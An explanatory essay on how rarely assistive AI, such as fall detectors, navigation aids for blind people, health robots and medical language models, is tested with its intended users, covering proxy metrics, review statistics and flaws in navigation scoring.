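# How often assistive AI is tested with the people it is meant to serve

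## What it means to validate assistive AI

Assistive AI is software, sometimes inside a robot or a wearable sensor, that helps people with things that disability, age or illness makes hard to do alone. Examples include an app that reads medicine labels aloud to blind people, a belt sensor that calls for help when an older person falls, and a chatbot that advises patients whether a symptom can wait. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that it does its job for the people who will depend on it, in the places where they will use it, without hurting them. Developers mostly begin with evidence that is easier to collect, such as a score on stored images or recordings. These scores help developers build the system, but they are weak proof of safety because a system can score well and still do harm.

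### Terms

Assistive AI is safety-critical when its errors can injure people or leave an injured person without help. Many of its users also cannot check what it tells them. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents for blind and low-vision people, gives the example of an agent that describes a crossing as clear. A blind pedestrian has no immediate way to confirm this before stepping off the kerb. Here, a vulnerable population is a group whose members are more likely than most people to suffer from an error, or less able to notice it and recover. Vulnerability depends on the task, so a blind engineer may be vulnerable to a bad walking instruction but not to bad advice about code.

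The intended users of a system are the people its makers say it serves. Researchers often test with stand-in participants instead, such as the six blindfolded sighted adults who tried a guide-dog robot in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026). A simulated user is software, often a language model, that plays the user in a test, such as a patient describing symptoms.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which software or human raters score a system. In a user study, people use the system on set tasks, usually briefly and with researchers watching. A field outcome is what happens to intended users in daily life or routine care, such as collisions, symptoms or hospital visits. When the benefit that matters is slow or expensive to measure, developers often measure or optimise an easier substitute, called a proxy metric. Researchers also need a comparison group, people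 who get something else or nothing, to tell whether the system caused a change. A randomised trial assigns people to the system or the comparison by chance.

An alignment claim is a claim that a system does what a group of people say they need. This requires more than accuracy. Hu and colleagues use "accessibility alignment" to mean that an agent's goals, behaviour and evaluation criteria fit the abilities, constraints and lived experience of blind users. In their view, an agent that gets someone to a destination by way of an unsafe crossing has failed. They base their account of blind people's needs on 778 tasks in 417 publications, and they concede that it may miss what blind people do outside research settings. This limitation matters because published tasks partly reflect what researchers found interesting.

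### Five questions and an invented obstacle detector

How far a test supports an alignment claim depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who took part: intended users, stand-in participants, simulated users or nobody?
2. In what setting: a laboratory, a supervised route, a ward, a home?
3. For how long: minutes, weeks, a year?
4. What did the researchers measure, and who chose it?
5. Compared with what: the person's usual aid, ordinary care, another device, nothing?

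Suppose a company builds a phone app that warns blind pedestrians of obstacles. It runs the app on 2,000 photographs of street obstacles, the app finds 1,900, and the company advertises 95% accuracy. The test had no human participants. A sighted person may well have taken the photographs, holding the camera level in good light, and a phone hanging from a pedestrian's neck will produce different pictures.

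The 100 misses matter more than the 1,900 hits. If 40 of the photographs show steps or kerbs going down and the app finds only 2 of them, it can still reach 95% by finding 1,898 of the other 1,960. Real systems have gaps like this. *Small yet Assistive* (2026) reports that a low-vision assistant achieved coverage of 5% for step changes and 66% for moving hazards. It attributes these results mainly to the rarity of such scenes in the training data, and states that the system is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own.

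The company's figure also doesn't measure false alarms. If every photograph contains an obstacle, an app that beeped at everything would score 100%. No one can convert 95% per photograph into a risk per walk, either. If the app had one independent chance to detect each obstacle, a walker who passed 60 would meet an average of three unannounced ones. But a camera captures each obstacle in many frames, which could make misses much rarer, unless the app fails in the same way in every frame and misses the same low branch every morning.

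Validation should also measure what the app adds to a white cane, which already finds many of the obstacles in the photographs by sweeping the ground. A cane is little help with a branch at face height, and in the survey *Navigating Independence* (2026), visually impaired people reported head-level obstacles most often. Many of the 32 respondents who used digital navigation aids also said they had limited time to react. If a warning comes one second late, a person walking at 1.2 metres per second has 1.2 metres less in which to stop. A test should therefore compare using a cane and the app with using a cane alone, at walking pace, and count collisions by height.

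How long a test lasts matters because people adapt. A walker who trusts the app might go faster, sweep the cane less carefully or take busier routes, and could end up with as many collisions as before. Another might switch the app off after two days because the beeping drowns out traffic. These are conjectures, but the photographs cannot rule them out. The company also chose the measure, and blind pedestrians might have asked instead for fewer warnings or for help with finding a doorway.

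### A wrong target: cost in place of health need

The best-documented case of a bad proxy metric in health care involves software that ranks patients by predicted risk. US health systems use it to allocate places in care-management programmes, which are expensive and give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and prediction target of one widely used product and compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

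The software used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of health need. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, a doctor received the patient's details and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

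Spending reflects medical need only to the extent that people get care. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, job and childcare demands, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' biases as likely reasons. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore give a sicker Black patient the same score as a healthier White one. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

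Standard checks did not expose this. A risk score *R* is calibrated across two groups for an outcome *Y* when people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The equation roughly held when *Y* was next year's cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. It failed when *Y* was illness. The Society of Actuaries' benchmark had the same defect as the product, because it judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) concludes that a conventional validity evaluation would have endorsed cost as a measure and cleared the model.

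To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. All three predicted costs and illness about equally well, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the target and 26.7% with active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new target that combined health with cost reduced it by 84%.

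Human review did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). Choosing the sickest patients within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

Cost was a defensible choice on its face, because the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers record spending carefully. The study is limited as evidence of harm because the 46.5% comes from a simulation and the researchers did not measure what happened to patients who missed out. Like cost, a count of diagnosed illnesses depends on access to doctors, though that probably makes the true gap larger. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings showed a gap in the same direction.

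### Stand-in participants: acted falls and real falls

Fall detectors are tested for the right event but on the wrong people. A typical detector uses an accelerometer at the waist to detect near-weightlessness, a hard impact and then a lying posture. It is meant to shorten the "long lie", the hours some people spend on the floor unable to get up, which can lead to dehydration, pneumonia and death. Recording 100 real falls takes roughly 100,000 days of monitoring, so developers asked healthy volunteers, many of them young, to fall onto mats.

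*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) was the first systematic test of such algorithms on real falls. It tested thirteen published algorithms on 29 recorded falls, nearly all by patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disorder that resembles Parkinson's disease and severely impairs balance. On average, the algorithms detected 57% of the falls. One of them had earlier detected all 240 falls acted out by ten young volunteers, with 0.6 false alarms a day. In the 2012 test, it detected 83% of the real falls and raised about five false alarms a day.

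Bagalà and colleagues trace the drop to several differences between staged and real falls. Developers had set their thresholds on recordings of volunteers, who knew they were about to fall and landed on mats that softened the impact. The patients fell onto beds and sofas, against walls or onto their knees, so the impact was often too gentle to reach the threshold, or the person never ended up lying flat, as the posture test required.

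Twenty-nine falls by people with a rare disease is thin evidence. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) tested whether modern machine learning has closed the gap, using 150 clinically verified falls by 54 people, from a collection whose participants averaged 76 years old. They trained six methods on 465 acted falls and ran them on the real ones, and separately trained the same methods on real falls. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real falls) and recall (the share of real falls that trigger an alarm).

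| Method | F1 on acted falls, trained on acted falls | F1 on real falls, trained on acted falls | Recall on real falls, trained on acted falls | F1 on real falls, trained on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
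| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Mantis, a model pre-trained to recognise general patterns in data recorded over time, came first on acted falls, so anyone choosing a detector from the first column would have picked it, but it missed 63% of the real falls. FallLM, a very simple method based on the force of the impact, came last on acted falls and first on real ones. The last column suggests that training on acted falls caused most of the problem, since the same Mantis architecture reached 0.83 after training on real falls. FallLM's readable features show part of the reason. After training on acted falls, all twenty of its strongest fall patterns involved a high impact, while after training on real falls they also included medium impacts.

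The 2026 test used only one collection of real falls. Each recording lasts 20 minutes, with a fall near the middle, so the test gives little idea of how often a detector would raise false alarms over an ordinary week.

Assistive AI is still usually tested with stand-ins for the people it is meant to serve. *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reviewed 243 studies and found that more than half relied mainly on acted falls in laboratories, while fewer than a third reported real-world validation with older adults. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found only thirteen studies, six of which tested only healthy adults or students. One of those six reported 100% accuracy from seven participants performing 105 actions.

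### The wrong setting and unexpected behaviour

Even with the right people, a stored recording is an easier test than a day of wear. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a notable drop in performance when models trained on stored accelerometer data have to work on a live stream. Over long hours of wear, even a high specificity (the share of harmless windows a detector correctly ignores) can mean many false alarms. Two days contain 2,880 one-minute windows, and Bagalà and colleagues calculate that a detector which wrongly flags 100 of them has a specificity of about 96%. That detector would raise about two false alarms an hour.

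The benchmark does not measure what people do with those alarms. According to Hu and colleagues, designers of AI agents tend to assume that users can check outputs, see mistakes and try again. Makers of alarm pendants assumed that a person who has fallen will press the button, but some older people do not, even when they are able to. Makers of automatic detectors assume that someone will respond. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 33 studies in hospitals and care homes, 20 of them on detection systems, and found that frequent false alarms contribute to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting.

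The same review found acceptance above 80% and better monitoring, but no consistent reduction in falls or injuries. The rate of injurious falls with the system was 0.56 times the rate without it in one trial (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.79) and 1.60 times in another (0.83 to 3.08). Both intervals include 1, so the system could have reduced or increased injurious falls in either trial.

A device that only reports falls after they happen is more fairly judged by how long people spend on the floor than by how many falls they have. Khanna and colleagues describe a three-month nursing-home pilot that comes close to measuring this. A radar detector alerted staff to the one fall among the 13 residents who had it, while staff discovered the two falls in the comparison group of 13 only later. Three falls are too few to support a conclusion, but the pilot tested the detector with its intended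 users where they live and recorded whether help came.

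## How often the intended users take part in tests

No count appears to cover assistive AI as a whole. Reviewers have counted within single fields, and their figures range from about 85% of accessibility papers at two computing conferences to 23% of a selection of navigation systems for blind people. Much of the difference comes from the sampling frame, the set of papers or systems eligible for the count. For example, a review limited to papers with user studies will find a high rate of user participation.

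### Accessibility research: many users, short tests

The highest figures come from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. *Review of Quantitative Empirical Evaluations of Technology for People with Visual Impairments* (Brulé, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2020) reviews work published up to 2019 in four of the field's leading venues: the conferences CHI and ASSETS and two associated journals. It includes 178 full papers, the oldest from 1988, that each reported at least one quantitative test with people. Visually impaired people took part in 208 of the 243 tests in these papers (86%) and were the only participants in 144 (59%).

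In 19 tests, sighted people stood in for the visually impaired people who were meant to use the system. Sixteen of these were pilots or early comparisons, in which researchers chose a design for visually impaired people to try later. Using stand-ins this way is sensible because few blind people live near any one university, researchers ask the same ones again and again, and a sighted volunteer can report that two vibration patterns feel identical. But sighted and blind people perform differently depending on the task and the technology, so a stand-in's speed or error rate does not reliably predict a blind person's.

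The tests look much weaker on setting and duration. Only 13 of the 243 (5%) took place in everyday life. Another 32 took place online or in places such as schools and airports. The rest took place in a laboratory or office, or had no stated location, in which case Brulé and colleagues assumed a laboratory or office. The median laboratory test lasted 66 minutes. Four tests ran for more than four days, none for more than two weeks. Only 102 of the 243 tests had a stated length, so the four are 1.6% of all tests and 3.9% of those with a known length. The other 141 may include some longer tests, though researchers would presumably have mentioned leaving a device in someone's home for a month.

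About 60% of the tests mainly measured task performance, such as speed or errors. The typical visually impaired participant therefore spent about an hour doing set tasks under observation, which is enough time to show whether someone can operate a device but not how they adapt to it.

The participants were also unusually young, with a median age of about 38. According to World Health Organization estimates that Brulé and colleagues cite, 82% of blind people are over 50. Only six of the 243 tests came with any report of participants' other impairments, such as hearing loss or limited mobility, which older people often have too. An audio guide that works for a 38-year-old with good hearing may be useless to an 80-year-old with hearing loss. Tests with visually impaired participants can therefore still leave out most of the people a system is for.

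*What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (Mack, McDonnell and colleagues, 2021) covers disability more widely, but only in papers from CHI and ASSETS. Of 506 accessibility papers from 2010 to 2019, 477 contained a user study, and 430 of those (90%, or 85% of all the papers) included disabled people or older adults. The settings look better here too, with 138 papers reporting a study at participants' homes, workplaces or other places they often visit, and 130 reporting one in a laboratory. However, the most common method was the interview, and interviewing people at home, though good research practice, doesn't test how a device works there.

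The groups of disabled or older participants were small, with a median size of 13. The median was 9 for autistic people, 10 for people with motor impairments, 13 for blind and low-vision people, 15 for older adults and 28 for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Mack and colleagues argue that small groups are not necessarily a limitation. They recommend methods that need fewer participants, such as case studies, because repeated recruitment wears out small communities and some people find taking part exhausting.

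Small studies with the intended users are good for finding design faults but close to useless for showing that a device is safe. A confusing menu confuses nearly everyone, so the first few participants will expose it. Less common problems, such as injuries, are easy to miss. Suppose a navigation aid would cause 1 user in 20 to fall during the test. The chance that none of *n* participants has such a fall is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 13 people and 63% for 9. Researchers would need 59 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If none of 13 people fall, the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 21%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

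Mack and colleagues also counted "proxies" in 38 of the 477 papers (8%). These were mostly parents, carers, therapists and teachers who spoke on a disabled person's behalf, rather than blindfolded volunteers. Seven of the 31 papers on autism used proxies, sometimes because researchers found it hard to communicate with participants directly. Disabled people also took part in 32 of the 38 papers, so their accounts can at least be compared with the proxies' accounts. A parent's opinion of a device is useful but not enough to settle an alignment claim.

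### Navigation aids: fewer than half of the papers

Many navigation aids for blind people appear in engineering journals, where a paper can describe just a new detector and its accuracy. Brulé and colleagues excluded such papers, but Belli, Barsocchi and colleagues did not in *Navigation Solutions for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons* (2026). In July 2024 they searched for English-language journal articles in computer science and engineering, published since 2020, whose titles mentioned navigation or positioning for blind or impaired people, and they kept 75 of them.

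Of the 75 papers, 33 (44%) reported a usability test. Belli and colleagues counted tests with blind and blindfolded people together, so 44% is best read as an upper limit on the share in which blind people tried the system. Ten papers (13%) reported no test campaign. The remaining 32 or so reported some testing, often in a room or corridor, but no usability test. Blind people contributed to the design in 39% of the 75 papers, for example through focus groups.

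The reviewers also graded each system on technology readiness, a nine-level scale that runs from basic research to a product proven in use. They put 60% of the systems at levels 4 to 6, which they reserve for prototypes tested in simulated or controlled conditions, and the other 40% at lower levels. No system reached level 7. Few of these designs were close to being ready for blind people to use in daily life, which partly excuses the missing user tests but not a title or abstract that presents the design as a working aid.

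In *From White Canes to Edge AI*, Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) chose 22 systems from a corpus of 108 studies to represent the field. They searched the full text of each source for user studies and distinguished blind participants from blindfolded ones. Five of the 22 systems (23%) had been tested with people confirmed to be blind or to have low vision. One more had been tested in a pilot with a single participant, whose sight is unknown.

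The five studies had 82 participants in total, with a median of 12 per study. Of these participants, 58 were blind or had low vision, 21 were sighted and wore blindfolds, and three were people whose sight Zandi and colleagues don't describe. One of the five studies counts as a test with blind users because one of its four participants was visually impaired.

These numbers are uncertain because the 22 systems are not a random sample and a keyword search can miss a user study that the developers published separately. The survey is also inconsistent about one of the five studies. Its table lists all twelve participants as blind or visually impaired, but its text describes a different study as the only one that did not use blindfolded stand-ins. The discrepancy matters because the twelve reportedly used their device for seven months, by far the longest test in the set.

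*Navigation Framework for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons based on Sensor Fusion* (2025) reports a test with ten people, a group with the same make-up as one of Zandi and colleagues' five mixed groups. Two were blind, three had visual impairments such as refractive errors or age-related loss, and five wore blindfolds and were "assumed to be as blind". A reviewer who can record only yes or no has to count this as a test with intended users, but someone deciding whether to trust the device on a staircase would want to know how the two blind testers did.

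Tests with even small or mixed groups can reveal problems that a benchmark cannot. Zandi and colleagues describe a belt designed to reduce the mental effort of getting around by signaling obstacles through vibration. It increased that effort in crowded spaces, where its ten testers, half of them blindfolded, became confused when several motors fired at once.

Three recent papers show how much practice still varies:

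- *InSight* (2026) describes a field study with 21 visually impaired people, all of whom used a white cane. They compared two versions of a phone assistant with Apple Maps on three routes of about 300 metres, each with five turns and two crossings with traffic signals, in areas that none of them had visited. These were intended users on real streets, with a comparison they could actually choose instead. But only three were blind, and nobody was over 49.
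- For *GuideNav* (2025), three experienced guide-dog handlers, all legally blind, tried a robot guide. Separately, two guide-dog trainers put the robot through a standard guide-dog evaluation, one of them blindfolded as the user and the other as the assessor. Here the stand-in had a specific job, because the aim was to judge the robot by the criteria that trainers apply to dogs.
- *MR.NAVI* (2025) reports on fourteen people without significant visual impairments. They tried the visual interface first and then put on blindfolds. One of the research questions was whether the app gives a visually impaired user useful information about the surroundings, and fourteen sighted people are in no position to answer it.

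By headcount alone, the blindfold study beats the guide-dog handlers by fourteen to three. It is the weaker evidence about what blind people need.

A review may record whom a system was designed for, which doesn't show who tested it. Vozna, Buzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Tools and applications to assist visually impaired people in navigation and orientation*, sorted 44 papers from 2015 to 2025 by target group. Most of the systems were for blind people with no remaining sight, and only a minority explicitly addressed low vision. This points to a mismatch between the systems and the visually impaired population, because only about 7% of visually impaired people are blind in the estimates that Brulé and colleagues use.

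### Health robots: real participants, single sessions

In robotics, it is harder to say who the intended users are. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies from 2012 to 2025 in which a robot tried to get people to exercise, eat better, take their medication or change a similar habit. The review only included studies that collected data from human participants, so all 39 had them. Nineteen studies recruited general adults or students, nine recruited older adults, four recruited children or adolescents, and two recruited clinical patients. The other five recruited passers-by in public places.

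More than 11 of the 39 robots may have been tested with their intended users, because who those users are depends on what the robot is for. Office workers are the right people to test a robot that reminds them to choose a healthier snack, but students are stand-ins when the robot is supposed to help frail people exercise safely. Xu and colleagues recorded who took part. To calculate how often robots were tested with their intended users, someone would have to compare the participants in each paper with the robot's stated purpose.

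Their figures on duration are easier to interpret. Fourteen of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies were one-time interactions. Matching their lists of participants and durations shows that five of the nine studies with older adults were also one-time interactions. The other four ran for six daily sessions, seven daily sessions, six weeks, and two months. One of the two studies with patients was a single encounter in a clinic, and the other ran in rehabilitation centres for between three and six months.

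A single session is a poor test of a robot that is meant to change a habit. Someone who does twenty squats for a robot may be responding to its advice or to its novelty. Xu and colleagues raise this problem and note that chatbot researchers run long studies more often. They attribute the difference partly to fragile hardware and partly to privacy concerns about a robot that monitors people for weeks. These are real obstacles to long studies, but they could also prevent such a robot from working in an ordinary home.

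### Medical language models: patient data without patients

By far the largest count concerns language models in medicine. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help them find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. The studies divide as follows:

| Type of test | Studies | Share of all studies |
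|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37.0% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |

Only 19 studies were prospective randomised trials, which is 1.8% of the studies with real patient data and 0.4% of the total. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30.

The mix of tests affects how good the models look. Language models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and Chen and colleagues found that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how well trained the humans were. More than three-quarters of the studies use exams or invented cases, so the literature is weak evidence about performance in a clinic, no matter how many studies it contains.

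In an earlier set of 519 studies, published between January 2022 and February 2024, only 5% used real patient care data. Some of the increase to 23% in about a year and a half is probably real, since hospitals have had time to set up tests on their own records. But the earlier set also included preprints, came from a different search and was sorted differently. If all 519 studies were also among the 4,609 and both sets of labels were right, about 25% of the remaining studies would have used real patient data, five times the earlier rate. A jump that large suggests that the two groups of reviewers also used different criteria for what counted as real patient data.

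Neither percentage measures how often patients take part. A researcher can give a model 500 old discharge summaries and compare its diagnoses with those in the files. The illnesses are real, but the patients may never hear of the study and have no chance to misread or ignore the model's answers. Such a test can show that a model can handle messy notes, but not what happens when a frightened person describes chest pain badly and the model's reply leaves out the obvious next question.

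Conversely, a study with invented cases may have hundreds of living participants, if researchers ask members of the public to act out an illness and consult a chatbot. These people only stand in for patients, but they supply the misunderstandings that stored records lack. For many medical tools, the intended user is a doctor. A trial that randomly assigns doctors to write their notes with or without a model tests it with its intended users, even though no patient uses it. So neither the 19 trials nor the 1,048 studies can be taken as the number in which patients used a model. Communicating with patients and educating them made up only 17% of the tasks in Chen and colleagues' review.

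### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

Side by side, the counts look like answers to one question:

| Review | What the reviewers counted | What got a study in | Closest figure to "intended users took part" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brulé and colleagues | 243 tests, 1988–2019 | A quantitative test with people | 86% included visually impaired people |
| Mack and colleagues | 506 papers, 2010–2019 | An accessibility paper at CHI or ASSETS | 85% included disabled or older people |
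| Belli and colleagues | 75 papers, 2020 to mid-2024 | A journal article with navigation for blind people in its title | 44% had a usability test, with blind or blindfolded people |
| Zandi and colleagues | 22 systems, 2016–2026 | The reviewers' choice as representative | 23% included confirmed blind or low-vision people |
| Xu and colleagues | 39 studies, 2012–2025 | A live test of a robot that promotes healthy behaviour | 28% recruited older adults or patients |
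| Chen and colleagues | 4,609 studies, 2022 to September 2025 | An evaluation of a language model in clinical medicine | 23% used real patient data |

The third column does most of the damage. The share of all papers in which intended users took part is the product of two other shares:

P(intended users took part) = P(test with people) × P(intended users took part | test with people)

Brulé and colleagues excluded papers that reported only algorithm accuracy, so their 86% measures only how often tests with people include the intended users. It is compatible with almost any overall rate, which also depends on how often technologies are tested with people at all. They cite a review by Kelly and Smith, which found that fewer than 10% of educational technologies for visually impaired children had undergone any quantitative test with people. If 10% of technologies were tested with people and 86%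 of those tests included the intended users, the overall rate would be just under 9%. With the 44% from the navigation journals, it would be 38%. Each calculation combines two different literatures, so neither result is a real estimate, but the gap between them shows how much the overall rate could vary with the same 86%.

Adding up the studies is no better. Combining the counts from Brulé, Mack and Chen and their colleagues gives 1,686 out of 5,358, or 31%. Without the medical studies, the total is 638 out of 749, or 85%. The result depends almost entirely on whether the total includes the largest review, which counted data rather than participants.

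The reviews also overlap. Brulé and Mack and their colleagues both searched CHI and ASSETS for the 2010s, so adding their figures together would count many tests with blind people twice. The units also differ. In the 2020 review, 53 of the 178 papers reported two or three tests, so they weigh more in a count of tests than in a count of papers. The two highest figures stop at 2019 and cover all kinds of technology. Web browsing was the most common subject in the 2020 review, at 24% of papers, compared with 15% for mobility. The review's 86% figure therefore mostly describes tools other than AI systems that guide people down a street.

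For navigation aids, the two reviews that included papers without user tests give the better estimate. Together they suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of published systems have been tested with at least one blind person. That range is based on fewer than a hundred papers, and at least one system seems to be in both reviews.

### What one audit would have to sample

To reach a single answer, auditors would have to count systems instead of papers. Developers may publish a detector in one journal and its user study in another, and a count of papers would then record one failure and one success for the same system. The auditors would list every system whose makers say it serves a vulnerable group, whether or not anyone has tested it. They could find some of these systems in engineering journals, accessibility conferences and medical journals. They would have to find the rest in app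 stores, manufacturers' catalogues and regulators' registers of authorised medical devices, because the products people use may never appear in a journal. Belli and colleagues, for instance, describe nine commercial navigation products but do not include them in their percentages.

From that list the auditors would draw a random sample within each field. If the true share is near one half, about 96 systems per field are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10²). With navigation, social robots and healthcare AI as the three fields, that means fewer than 300 systems, a smaller job than several of the existing reviews. The overall rate is then a weighted average,

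*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

where each *p* is a field's share of systems tested with intended users and each *w* is that field's share of the full list.

The testing rate depends on whether each system counts equally or is weighted by its number of users. Suppose there are ten navigation aids. One is an app with a million users, whose makers tested it with blind people, and the other nine are untested university prototypes with few or no users. Only 10% of the systems have been tested, but almost all users rely on the tested one. If the app were untested and the nine prototypes tested, the rate would be 90% by system but close to zero by user. A funding agency might care about the share of systems tested, but someone worried about injuries should want the share of users whose system was tested.

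For each sampled system, the auditors would record the answers to all five questions and count intended users, stand-ins and simulated users in separate columns. If a paper leaves out an answer, such as how long a test lasted, they should write to the developers before recording it as "unknown". The auditors could also ask which version of the system people tested, since a company can replace the model inside an app and leave an old user study on its website.

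## Walking aids for blind people

Blind people have not tested most published walking aids, so automatic scores are often the only evidence of how well the aids work. Detection accuracy measures how well a system finds obstacles. To test how well it chooses and follows a route, developers can borrow measures from robotics, where researchers send a virtual agent on many trips through digital buildings and count how often it reaches its destination and how often it hits something.

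### Simulated collisions and path length

A collision rate from a simulator depends on the size of the simulated body. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) proposed standard test scenarios, some of which use an agent 20 centimetres wide. That agent fits easily through a 40-centimetre gap, which is too narrow for most adults, and a person holding a guide robot's handle needs even more space. Collision counts also leave out harm without contact, such as when a guide robot stops so abruptly that its user trips. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) says that safe robots should also avoid behaviour that leads people to injure themselves.

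Anderson and colleagues were a working group looking for one measure that all navigation researchers could share. They recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of trips. For each trip *i*, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the goal and 0 if it doesn't, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it reaches every goal by paths twice as long as necessary, or if it takes the shortest path to half of its goals and fails to reach the rest.

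Imagine two routes to a pharmacy. One is 100 metres long and crosses a busy road with no signal. The other is 125 metres long because it goes round by a crossing with lights. If the walker arrives safely both times, the scores are:

- risky route: 1 × 100 / max(100, 100) = 1
- detour: 1 × 100 / max(125, 100) = 0.8

A route planner tuned only to maximise SPL would keep choosing the risky crossing until more than a fifth of trips over it failed, because only then would the crossing's average score drop below 0.8. SPL also gives every failed trip a zero, so stopping at the wrong door counts the same as being hit by a car.

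The size of the penalty does not depend on danger. On a 500-metre walk, the same 25-metre detour would score 0.95. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists among the known faults of SPL that it allows little deviation on short routes and much more on long ones. A cane user who follows the walls along two sides of a square, instead of crossing the open ground diagonally, would score 0.71 for a good decision.

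Developers can fix the pharmacy example by deleting the unsignalled crossing from the map. The shortest permitted path is then 125 metres, so the detour scores 1. But somebody has to decide which crossings to delete, and the right choice differs between a confident commuter and someone who lost their sight last year. Anderson and colleagues designed SPL to compare robots and virtual agents, not to certify advice to pedestrians. They also encouraged researchers to report other measures, including contacts with obstacles.

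*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls success weighted by path length (SPL) a key metric, and gives three metres as the typical maximum distance from the goal that counts as success. A blind person who stops three metres from the right door could be at the door of the shop next to it, or on the wrong side of the kerb.

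Some proposed fixes to SPL (Success weighted by Path Length) would make it worse for blind walkers. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises SPL for favouring tight turns around obstacles and ignoring pauses, and weights success by time instead. This makes sense for a delivery robot, but it would penalise a blind pedestrian for stopping at the kerb to listen for traffic.

### Mobilio: one path and one obstacle course

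Mobilio is a phone navigation app that Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade of Harvard presented in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2026. Its developers first surveyed more than 100 blind or low-vision people about what they needed, according to *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an account from Harvard's engineering school. Respondents wanted reliable turn-by-turn directions, continuous guidance along pavements and paths, and help detecting and avoiding obstacles. By comparison, the preliminary study for *InSight* consisted of observing one visually impaired man outdoors and then interviewing him.

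The walker wears the phone on the chest, listens through open-ear headphones and carries a white cane. Respondents in *Navigating Independence* clearly favoured wearable, hands-free systems like this, even though phone apps were the digital aids they used most. A vision model labels the parts of each camera image as pavement, crossing, road and so on. Liu trained it on images taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint because most public collections of street images come from cars, and models trained on them often mislabel the surfaces that matter to someone on foot. The app plans a path using these labels, GPS, motion sensors and, on phones that have it, lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

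Mobilio guides people with beeps that seem to come from the left or right. As a person walks, the app measures how accurately they follow the beeps and adjusts the cues and their pitch patterns to suit them. This is sensible because people differ a lot in what they find easy to follow, but accuracy in following beeps is a proxy metric. It would not show whether the beep a walker follows most closely is also the one that most distracts them from an approaching car, which might be the case.

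Liu and Slade tested the app, Mobilio, with 14 volunteers from the Carroll Center for the Blind in Newton, Massachusetts. Nine were blind and five had other visual impairments, according to Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026), the publisher's press release. The volunteers walked a planned outdoor path and an indoor obstacle course, both with a cane and Google Maps and with a cane and Mobilio.

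| Measure | Average change with Mobilio |
|---|---|
| Time on the outdoor path | about 13% less |
| Verbal corrections on the outdoor path | about 72% fewer |
| Contacts with obstacles indoors | about 41% fewer |
| Time on the indoor course | about 17% more |

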